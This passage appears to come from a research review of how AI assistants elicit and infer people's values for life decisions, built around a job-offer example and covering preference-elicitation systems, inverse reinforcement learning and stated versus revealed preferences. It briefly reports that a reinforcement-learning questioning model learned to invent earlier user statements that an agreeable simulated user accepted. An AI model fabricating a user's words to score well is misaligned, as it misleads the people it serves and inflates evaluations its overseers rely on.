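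People can also write whatever they like. A language model rates how strongly the text bears on each consideration and in which direction, and GUIDE uses the ratings to adjust the probabilities by a limited amount. For example, "I love volatility" would lower the probability of weight sets that favour safe portfolios.

GUIDE scores each structured question by its expected information gain. Some types of question have a high expected gain but rarely yield that much information, so the system lowers the score of any type whose recent questions failed to reduce GUIDE's uncertainty. It then asks the question with the highest adjusted score.

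When GUIDE's uncertainty about the ranking has stayed low for several rounds, it prepares to stop by asking a few final questions, choosing those most likely to overturn its leading recommendation. If the answers don't change the recommendation, GUIDE presents it along with the runner-up. Otherwise, it resumes questioning.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE only on simulated investors. Claude Sonnet 5 played five of them, including an aggressive young investor and a cautious retiree, each with hidden weights that determined the best of 75 portfolios. The test measured regret, or how far the recommended portfolio fell short of the best one according to those weights. The comparison included OPEN and PEBOL. PEBOL, from *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024), estimates each item's value directly, then has a language model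 write a question about some aspect of a promising item.

| Method | Regret after 1 round | After 5 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE, either/or questions only, no population data or discovery phase | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| GUIDE, either/or questions only | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| GUIDE, all question types | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

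GUIDE's extra question types contributed little to these results. The version limited to either/or questions started just as well, because it had the same discovery phase and the same information from a national survey of investors. After five rounds the full system got worse, and by the fifteenth even the most stripped-down version performed as well. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that late questions of less-used types disturbed weights that already fitted well. The test overrode the stopping rule by running a fixed 15 rounds, and they expect the rule to prevent this problem in practice.

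The advantage over ordinary language models was less clear. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 interviewed the same investors without Bayesian methods. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner with two of the five investors but was only competitive with the other three.

The comparison with OPEN and PEBOL also favoured GUIDE in ways unrelated to its questions. GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the other two ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Every simulated investor's preferences were also defined as a fixed weighted sum of portfolio features, which is the kind of preference GUIDE is designed to find. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

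### Using other people's answers

An assistant can ask fewer questions if it has learned which preferences tend to go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, which learns these patterns from the complete profiles of many users. Each answer from a new user then updates CAPE's estimates of preferences it has not asked about. For example, if someone rejects a conversational tone, CAPE infers that they may like formality and asks about formal definitions next.

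Bose and colleagues scored responses on a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is one written with the user's full profile. After five questions, CAPE averaged 80.8, against 68.5 for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. CAPE also reached the same quality with 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer questions.

The questions helped less than those figures suggest. Asking no questions and giving every user a response suited to the average user scored between 72 and 82, depending on the subject. This beat the reinforcement-learning model on three of the four subjects, and CAPE, with five questions, scored only about five points higher. Choosing the questions well instead of at random saved about one question per user. CAPE learned how people like things explained, such as with humour or worked examples, and preferences about jobs and relationships may not follow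 such regular patterns.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to values, using answers that 5,652 people in the US and UK had given to the World Values Survey on subjects such as religion, politics and trust. It summarises each person as 32 numbers. It picks the question whose answer should give the most information about that person's other answers, and stops when the best remaining question is expected to give less than a set fraction of the information expected from the first.

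On average, VISTA stopped after 8.1 of 131 available questions. Those answers produced 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that a person's full set of answers would have produced, and two questions alone produced 70.1%. A standard adaptive questionnaire stopped after 6.7 questions with 31.2% of the improvement. VISTA's advantage largely disappeared on PrimeX, a smaller American survey about science, medicine, risk and general beliefs about the world. There, VISTA used about a quarter of the 33 questions and achieved 62.5% of the improvement, which was statistically indistinguishable from the standard method's result.

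VISTA's test used real people's recorded answers, so it is stronger evidence than a test on invented users. But the test shows only that a few survey answers predict other survey answers. Xu and colleagues point out that general values predict everyday behaviour only weakly, and we don't yet know whether VISTA's profiles would help with a concrete dilemma.

Shared patterns also cause errors that more careful wording won't fix. On PrimeX, VISTA's accuracy fell by 3.7 points on questions where the person held the majority view, because their other answers sometimes suggested a different one. The same could happen with the job offer. If people who put their relationship first usually also want a settled life, an assistant might assume this, without asking, of someone who is desperate to leave town. It would then lean towards advising them to stay for a reason they don't share. Bose and colleagues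 recommend telling users which preferences the system has inferred and letting them correct it. For a personal decision, the assistant should do this before it recommends anything.

### Considerations nobody raises

Suppose the person with the job offer wants to stay mainly because their mother lives nearby and is getting frail. They haven't mentioned this, and the assistant is tracking only the relationship, work and income. Each time they choose to stay, it raises the probability of weight sets that put more on the relationship, because nothing else on its list could explain the choice. After a few answers, it may be confident that they are staying for the relationship. If the partner then agrees to come along, the assistant will wrongly recommend moving, even though the mother will still be in the old city.

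Expected information gain covers only the possibilities already in the assistant's model, so it cannot show when a question about something else would be more useful. More questions of the same kind would only make the assistant more confident. OPEN has this weakness because it fixes its ten features at the start.

GUIDE can add considerations during the conversation, but only ones that correspond to measured features of the options. This works for portfolios, which have figures for fees and volatility. Most personal decisions have no such data, so an assistant would have to ask the person, or guess, how each option would affect their mother, for example.

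As a simple precaution, the assistant can ask an open question early, such as "What would you miss most if you left?", and another before making its recommendation. An interview like GATE's is useful for this even if a Bayesian model chooses the other questions.

The assistant also has to interpret "I don't know". *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to ask about films, starting with broad questions and moving to specific ones. The simulated user says "I don't know" whenever its profile lacks an answer, and the paper treats that reply as having no preference. A real person who gives the same reply when asked about living apart from their partner may never have thought about it, which is a good reason to keep asking.

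### Simulated users and real people

A simulated user with hidden weights gives researchers a correct answer to compare against, which real people can't provide. But the weights stay the same throughout the interview, and the user has no reason to mislead anyone. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out noisy, inconsistent and changing preferences.

Simulated users can also be too agreeable. When Bose and colleagues tried a more cooperative one, the reinforcement-learning model learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to real users, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators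 showed too little real uncertainty and made the systems under test look more successful than they were with people. Customer service is very different from personal advice, but uncertainty is likely to be more common when someone is deciding whether to leave a partner behind. Li and colleagues found that simulated people could stand in for real ones on articles and email addresses, but not on the moral questions.

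Zilberstein and colleagues tested their method on 26 members of academic communities, who compared possible results of a heart transplant system, such as more years of life gained against fairer access for disadvantaged patients. Finding each person's weights took about 40 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. The weights then matched 75.8% of participants' answers to ten further questions each. Language models that also read participants' written explanations did no better than the weights. The study left out people who gave up, which they did after 8.3 questions on average, so the results describe unusually patient participants.

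An assistant advising on the job offer would not need such precise weights, but people may well lose patience after about eight questions, so the first few matter most.

Asking people questions can also make them check the advice less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people recommendations on everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a car. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Some recommendations broke a requirement that the participant could see on the screen, such as a delivery deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others, and they spent less time reading. They accepted 60% when the mistake was in the part of the decision they had been asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

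The recommendations also fitted their preferences better, so the questions alone may not explain the difference. But the recommendations were still wrong even though the preferences were right, and the same could easily happen with the job offer. An assistant might ask sensible questions about the relationship but overlook that the new job starts before the lease ends. After asking its questions, it should list the facts and requirements it relied on and ask the person to check them.

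## Inferring values from past choices

People lose patience with questions, but an assistant can also learn from the many decisions they have already made. Suppose the person with the job offer has turned down three promotions at their present company. An assistant might conclude that they don't care much about advancement, and count this against moving for a better job. The conclusion could be wrong even if the assistant has all its facts right, because what people do depends on their fears, beliefs and circumstances as well as their values.

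### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals behind behaviour by working out which goals would make that behaviour sensible. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer sets a reward, such as 1 point for winning a chess game and −1 for losing, and the system learns by trial and error how to earn as much of it as possible. When the behaviour is a person's, the reward to be inferred is whatever that person is trying to get, so it plays the same role as a utility function.

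In a common version, the system starts with arbitrary weights for considerations such as pay, free time and interesting work. It calculates what someone with those weights would have done in each situation, compares this with what the person did, adjusts the weights to shrink the difference, and then repeats the process. If the starting weights predict that the person would accept two of the three promotions, the system might raise the weight on free time until it predicts refusals. The calculation also covers later consequences, since someone may refuse one promotion to stay available for a better one.

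Economists independently developed a nearly identical method, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. An assistant advising on a career has far less data, since few people turn down more than a handful of promotions. Jobs also differ in more ways than routes do.

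### The exponential choice model

To learn from a choice, the system needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how reliably people pick the option they value most. The usual one is:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The system calculates exp(β × value) for every option, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities of the person choosing each option sum to 1. β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses the option they value most. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section, where β equals 1/T.

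Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that refusing a promotion is better for this person by one unit of value, because they prize their free time, or that accepting is better by one unit, because they prize the work. With β = 2, a person who prizes free time refuses 88% of the time, and a person who prizes the work refuses 12% of the time. After three refusals, the assistant is 99.8% sure that the person prizes free time. With β = 0.5, it is only 82% sure.

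The choices alone cannot reveal the right β, because someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can behave exactly like someone who cares little but chooses carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a case where the researcher already knows the reward.

A wrong β is sometimes harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that misjudging how random a person's choices are can multiply every inferred value by the same number, which leaves the person's priorities in the same order. But the assistant in the example fixed the sizes of the values in advance, so a wrong β changes how confident it becomes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting β too high is especially harmful.

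One argument for the exponential formula is that it assumes very little. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it by assuming only that a person settles for options that are good enough on average. But the formula can give odd results. If accepting and refusing a promotion have equal value, it gives a 50% chance of accepting. If the company offers two almost identical promotions instead, the chance of accepting one of them rises to 67%, even though the second is no better than the first. The formula also inherits the limits that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see in utility functions.

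Researchers also disagree about what causes the apparent randomness in a person's choices. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute it to reasons that the person can see but the observer can't, while some versions of inverse reinforcement learning treat it as error. The formula can be the same in both cases, but an assistant should ask about the reason if it suspects an unseen one, and help the person avoid repeating the choice if it suspects a mistake.

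Neither interpretation handles fear of failure well, because that fear would push the person to refuse every time. The assistant would count the same mistake three times, as it would with repeated answers to questions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes using a lower β wherever a bias is likely. This would make the assistant less sure that the person values free time highly, but the assistant still wouldn't learn that they had wanted the promotions.

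### Why opposite values can explain the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is much more fundamental than particular biases. They model behaviour as the product of a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

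| Planner | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: does what serves the reward best | Free time matters more than advancement | Refuses |
| Anti-rational: does what serves the reward worst | Advancement matters more than free time | Refuses |
| Indifferent: refuses promotions whatever the reward | Anything, or nothing at all | Refuses |

The second row also fits the refusals because it reverses both the reward and the planner. If the first reward is R, the second is minus R, so the best option becomes the worst, and a planner that always picks the worst option makes the same choice as before. The refusals alone do not rule this out, although nobody would seriously suggest it about a colleague.

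Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more lifelike example. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has bet confidently, and she calls with a very strong hand. She may want to win Bob's money and infer from the odds that his hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

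Watching Alice for longer would not settle the question, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer can explain each new action by changing the planner instead of the reward. An observer could learn a lot from a hand in which Alice knew Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

Even when we know how a person chooses, several different rewards can fit their behaviour. More observations do help with this older and milder problem. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, if we know how the person chooses, seeing them in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards, up to a constant.

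When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The indifferent planner is hardly more than such a description, so it is one of the simplest explanations. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs, so any explanation is about as simple as its opposite.

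They argue that the explanation most people would accept is longer, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment they cite, having people think about the last digits of their social security number changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include many such details.

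This last step is a conjecture, and it may fail because human behaviour is very complicated. The shortest description of that behaviour might combine a person's real wants with their real biases. A preference for simplicity would then rule out the indifferent planner, but it would still barely favour the true explanation over its opposite. Which of those two is shorter could depend on the programming language used to describe them.

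An assistant can still predict behaviour without choosing between the three rows of the table, since they all lead to the same forecast of another refusal, but it does need to choose between them to give advice. Rohin Shah explains in *What is ambitious value learning?* that a system that imitates people can at best match them, and one meant to do better has to know which of their actions were mistakes.

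Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably. Observation alone cannot supply these. One example is treating regret as a sign of a mistake. This is an assumption because saying "I wish I'd taken it" is also behaviour, and some planner can explain it without the person having made a mistake.

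In the discussion below the post, Shah describes another assumption of this kind, that people may be mistaken in anything they do but not in what they say about how they want their life to go. The person whose proposal Shah was describing replied that they were almost certainly mistaken about that too. An assistant has to make some assumptions of this kind, though it can choose them carefully.

### Four explanations for three refusals

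Someone may have refused three promotions because they valued free time, feared failing, didn't know the terms, or had a sick parent and no real option. If each explanation gives a 90% chance of refusing any one promotion, each gives about a 73% chance of refusing all three. The assistant therefore needs evidence other than the refusals to favour one explanation over another.

| Explanation | What it implies for the new job | Evidence that would support it |
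|---|---|---|
| They value free time | Longer hours should count heavily against moving | They have no regrets, and they used the time they kept |
| They feared failing | The refusals say little about whether they want the job; talking to someone who does similar work may help | They were keen until the offer became real, and regretted refusing soon afterwards |
| They didn't know the terms | They should get the hours, pay and duties in writing before deciding | They were surprised when they learned what the promotions involved |
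| A sick parent left them no real option | If the parent no longer needs care, the refusals should not count against moving; if the parent does, moving away may be harder than a promotion would have been | The illness covered all three refusals, and they asked whether the company could wait |

Regret is useful evidence, but "Do you regret it?" is too vague. Someone who cared for a parent may be sad about the lost career and still be sure they did the right thing. The assistant could ask someone who refused an offer whether they would refuse again knowing only what they knew then, and whether they would refuse knowing what they know now. Someone who refused because they valued free time would probably say yes to both. Someone who misunderstood the terms would say yes only to the first, and someone who was afraid might say no to both. Someone who refused because a parent was sick may also say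 yes to both, so the assistant should ask what they would have done if the parent had been well.

Reasons given at the time are useful because hindsight hasn't altered them, but they are not always honest. People often give an employer whichever reason sounds most polite, so "family reasons" could mean a sick parent or hide a fear of failing.

Further choices can also help. If the person happily takes on difficult projects that don't add to their hours, fear becomes a less likely explanation and free time a more likely one. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule out this inference, because the assistant is comparing only four explanations instead of every possible planner. Narrowing the list to those four required normative assumptions.

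The inference depends on which options the person had. If the sick parent made accepting impossible, the person would have refused whatever they thought of the work, so the assistant can learn nothing from the refusals about how they value it. In that case, the assistant in the earlier calculation should have stayed at 50%, but it reached 99.8% because it assumed the person could have accepted.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examine the errors a robot makes when it is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack. If the robot assumes the shopper saw both packs, it infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

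They then simulated the problem in small grid worlds, where a robot inferred a simulated person's goals from the route the person took. When the robot was wrong about which routes were available, this usually didn't change what it did. The results were worst when the best route was one that only the robot thought was possible, and the person also had routes that the robot hadn't considered. The harm in these cases could be about ten times the maximum harm in the most similar cases. At the extreme, a robot can conclude that the person wants the opposite of what they want.

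*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that when travel records seem to show a preference for staying at home, the cause may instead be childcare or a lack of usable transport.

Deciding that someone had "no real option" also takes judgement, because the record of what happened doesn't show which alternatives were realistic. The person with the sick parent could perhaps have paid for care or asked a sibling to help. If the assistant counts these as options, the refusals show how much the person wanted to look after the parent themselves. Otherwise, they show nothing about the person's values.

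Missing information causes a similar difficulty, because people choose based on what they believe about their options. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believe about where to serve. They could do this because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win. In the promotions example, the assistant doesn't know what the person wanted or what they believed about the job, and it can't work out both from the refusals.

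### Learning from a wrong model

Any choice model an assistant uses will be wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferences fail. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites this and later work as evidence that inferred rewards can be highly sensitive to errors in the choice model.

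The values an assistant infers may be wrong without any sign of it in the output. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of how a person chooses still yields a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own. Rawat and Rust add that a wrong reward can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions in new circumstances. An assistant might therefore explain everything the person did at their present company but misjudge how they would feel about a job elsewhere.

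*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers a more encouraging result for people whose behaviour in every setting fits a single reward that differs slightly from their true one. With enough data, a system that learns from them will make decisions about as good as their own. This guarantee is valuable for a robot learning from an expert, but much less useful to someone who turned down three promotions out of fear, because a system that decides only as well as they did could advise them to turn down the next one.

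*Supervised Reward Inference* proposes learning how behaviour relates to goals by watching people do tasks whose goals researchers already know. This suits activities such as driving, where nobody wants to hit an obstacle. It would be hard to do for careers or relationships, where researchers rarely know what the right choice was for a particular person. People also get better at choosing. The person's first refusal, for instance, may have come before they knew what a manager does all day. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods that model human error assume people choose the same way throughout, and tries to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning.

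### How people and language models read others

People work out what others want every day and often agree about it, even though Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and the mistakes they make. For example, a friend who heard about the three refusals would probably ask about the parent and would never consider an anti-rational planner. An assistant could use the same shared assumptions.

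People only partly share the assumptions they use to infer values from choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Observers might also disagree about whether a sick parent left the person no option or the refusals were a free choice.

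A language model's training text includes many explanations of why people did things, so the model probably picks up many of these assumptions. The best evidence comes from Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. They gave models descriptions of 47 choices between groups of sweets and asked which choices showed the strongest preference for a particular sweet. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.87 when the items were electric shocks instead of sweets.

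People tend to interpret others' choices as more rational than they are, so a model can agree with people and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues found a similar tendency when the models predicted real people's choices in 9,831 problems about gambles. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the highest average payoff, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. A model with this tendency could easily mistake three refusals for a considered preference and overlook the fear behind them.

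Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may differ. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models become more advanced, their own answers become more human-like in tasks about preferences, while advanced models often answer rationally in tasks about beliefs. How models answer for themselves may not match how they interpret other people. The tests with sweets and gambles also didn't include circumstances such as a sick parent or misunderstood terms, so good results on them don't show that a model could explain the promotions.

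A language model may be more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to list what someone might want and estimate how likely each action would be if they wanted it. The system then updates the probability of each possible goal as the person acts, for example by walking towards one restaurant when others are closed. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses language models to list what else a person could have done, since the alternatives people imagine strongly affect what they infer.

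An assistant could make both kinds of list for the three promotions. Unlike an observer who has only records, it can then show the lists to the person and ask which options they really had before treating any refusal as evidence of what they value.

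## When stated priorities and actual choices disagree

Suppose the person with the job offer says the relationship comes first, but has twice moved for work over a partner's objections. The person had savings both times and could have stayed. The assistant has asked about their circumstances and found nothing in them that reconciles the moves with this priority. Should it rely on the stated priority or on the past choices?

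Researchers have started to compare people's stated priorities with their past choices by checking which better predicts what they choose next. So far, past choices have been slightly better predictors.

### Written instructions and past choices

Ellis and Huang (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Should I State or Should I Show?* They start from a familiar problem with instructing AI agents. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with an extremely long layover because they never thought to rule it out.

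In one experiment, 267 US adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. Their bonus could depend on what the agent chose, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. Finally, they chose from 13 new, similar pairs themselves.

Ellis and Huang then had Claude Opus 4.5 predict each person's new choices from different information.

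| What the AI agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote after seeing the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

The gap between people's instructions and their choices is statistically reliable but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices predicted 75% of choices, so Claude probably missed little of the information in them.

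Two choices were enough to match a person's written instructions if they came from the harder questions. Two easy ones, where one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average, gave only 68%. An answer reveals little if almost everyone would give it, as with the earlier questions about the job offer.

The instructions Claude wrote did about as well as the choices, so a written description can contain most of the useful information. People's own descriptions left out much of it. They averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, and used words such as "highest" and "chance" where Claude wrote about "expected value". Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Some participants may also have written as little as they could.

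An assistant could therefore write the description itself and let the person correct it, as Bose and colleagues recommend for inferred preferences. The quality of the description matters, though. When Ellis and Huang repeated the test with GPT-5.4, it predicted only 71% of choices using instructions it had written, no better than with the instructions people wrote themselves. It reached 74% with the instructions Claude had written.

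Words worked worst for people whose choices no utility function can explain. The experiment included questions designed to reveal such choices. With prizes of $30 and $40, for example, one pair would offer:

- $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $40
- a 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $40

Someone who prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40 must value $30 at more than 0.8 times the value of $40. They should then also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40, because this choice only divides both chances by four. Yet many people take the certain $30 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $40 in the second. Each participant could show up to four inconsistencies of this general kind. Each inconsistency lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 percentage points and of predictions from choices by 2.6 points. Among people who showed none, the two kinds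 of prediction were about equally accurate.

This makes sense if inconsistent people follow rules that are hard to describe. "I take a smaller prize if it's certain, but when nothing is certain I go for the bigger one" is more complicated than "I avoid risk", and most people have probably never noticed that they choose this way.

People also could not tell which method worked better for them. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and the two methods tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked participants which of the two agents should choose for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not reliably better than chance. A setting that lets users decide whether an assistant learns from their words or their behaviour would therefore be little help.

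These results apply only partly to life decisions. The participants had just made 13 choices very similar to the ones the agents had to predict, whereas hardly anyone has considered moving to another city 13 times. People can also describe things that their past choices never involved, such as a parent who has recently become frail.

A more basic limitation is that the experiment uses the person's next choices as the right answers, so it measures prediction rather than the quality of advice. Someone who says "I keep putting work first and I want to stop" may go on putting work first, but the assistant can still learn from the statement what they want help with. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their words and choices differ because of short-sightedness or a wish to look good.

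### Giving the wrong reason

People can also be wrong about why they choose as they do. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 professionals pairs of imaginary work emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help them answer. The emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine.

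Over 750 comparisons, people tended to want help with emails that took effort to answer. The strength of their preference had a correlation of 0.60 with effort and about zero with urgency. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first on average. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their comments at the end.

Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails come to mind easily because they are stressful, and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I wanted to avoid the work". Both explanations could apply to the job offer. A person may remember the argument before their last move better than the year of boredom that led to it. "My relationship comes first" also sounds more respectable than "my career comes first", even when talking to a chatbot.

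The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. People ranked urgency first (average rank 2.06) and effort a close second (2.18). To test how much accuracy would be lost by relying on these rankings, Lai and colleagues gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%. These weights predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights derived from people's behaviour. A near tie in the rankings does not justify a gap of ten percentage points in the weights, so the rule for turning ranks into weights may have caused some of the loss in accuracy.

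Urgency could also matter in a way that the overall correlation doesn't show. Participants seemed keener on help with urgent routine emails than with urgent unfamiliar ones, though this pattern was not statistically significant. A person who accepts help with one email because it is urgent, and refuses it with another for the same reason, could truthfully say that urgency matters to them.

### Measuring the wrong thing

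A mismatch between words and choices may come from how the researcher measured them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied PRISM, a public collection of conversations with chatbots from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models.

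Chen and colleagues first measured each quality with a feature that a computer could count. They counted words of caution for safety, and numbers and capitalised words for being factual. People who said they cared more about a quality did not reliably reward the matching feature. On this evidence, participants appeared not to know what they wanted.

But most of these features were poor measures. For example, answers with more words of caution did not seem safer to readers. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. People who put a high priority on a quality did give higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. The link vanished when the researchers matched each priority with a different quality, so it does not just reflect some models being better at everything.

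Suppose someone says they value independence and then takes a job with fixed hours. An assistant that measures independence by flexible hours will conclude that they don't mean what they say. But they may have meant the freedom to decide how to do the work, which the job offers in full. The assistant should ask what they mean by independence at work before treating the choice as a contradiction.

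Specific requests can reveal things that general priorities leave out. Chen and colleagues found that longer answers tended to get higher ratings, and that length mattered more than any other feature they measured, although the survey had never asked about it. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, which their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict. Similarly, an assistant can learn more about how someone feels about commuting from "I can't face another two-hour commute" than from a high score for personal security.

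Knowing about the individual barely improved predictions. A model trained on everyone's ratings put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. The most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model added 1.11. People differed consistently in what they rated highly, but half of them had six or fewer conversations, too few to measure those differences well.

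Frequent AI users were no better than others at describing their priorities in either study, and in Lai and colleagues' study neither were people who handled more email. We don't know whether experience helps people describe their priorities in life decisions. People probably think harder about whether to leave a partner than about why they liked a paragraph, but they also have stronger reasons to deceive themselves.

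### Why choices can mislead too

An assistant should not dismiss what people say in favor of what they do. In "How Are Preferences Revealed?" (2008), the economists John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's choices from the person's actual interests, and describe several conditions under which the two are likely to differ.

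One explanation is that the person never actively chose. Someone who has kept the same pension plan for ten years may never have opened the letters about it. With the job offer, staying is the default because the offer will lapse if the person does nothing. A record of staying in one place is therefore weaker evidence of what someone wants than a record of moving, which takes effort.

Choices are also less reliable evidence of a person's values when their good and bad effects arrive at different times. A signing bonus comes in the first month, but the strain on a relationship may take a year to show, so people may give the bonus more weight than they later think it deserved. Complicated options, inexperience and persuasive marketing are other warning signs, and a first move arranged by a flattering recruiter could involve all three. Even a careful and well-informed person can choose only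 from the options they have, as with the sick parent in the earlier example.

Beshears and his co-authors suggest giving more weight to choices that people make actively, with good information and some experience. By that standard, the person's second move is better evidence than their first, because they already knew what moving had done to a relationship. An assistant could tell them this and ask what they were hoping would be different. It still could not settle the matter from the moves alone.

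Beshears and his co-authors also count what people report about their preferences as evidence, which leaves room for the regrets discussed earlier.

### When the question changes the ranking

Sometimes a person's answers conflict even though they have the facts right. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this in 1971 with pairs of gambles. One gamble in each pair offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

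Suppose someone prefers a 90% chance of $10 to a 20% chance of $50. When asked for prices, however, they value the first gamble at $9 and the second at $12, and would buy or sell at those prices. A trader could exploit them in three steps:

1. The trader buys the 90% gamble from them for $9.
2. The trader sells them the 20% gamble for $12.
3. The trader offers to swap it for the 90% gamble, and they accept because they prefer that one.

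They now hold the gamble they started with and have $3 less. Every step matched an answer they had given.

A common explanation is that people asked to price a bet start from the size of the prize and adjust down too little. When they choose between bets, they focus more on the chance of winning, so the form of the question changes how much weight they give each consideration.

The same thing could reverse the advice about the job. Suppose the original scores for staying and moving still hold, but the assistant asks, "Would you rather stay or move?" and the person answers as if the relationship had a weight of 0.65, work 0.25 and income 0.10. Staying then scores 0.635 and moving 0.565.

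Now suppose the assistant asks, "What salary would you need to make moving worthwhile?" The question draws attention to money, so income's weight rises to 0.30 and the other two weights shrink in proportion. Staying now scores 0.58 and moving 0.62, so the assistant would recommend moving, although it would have recommended staying after the other question.

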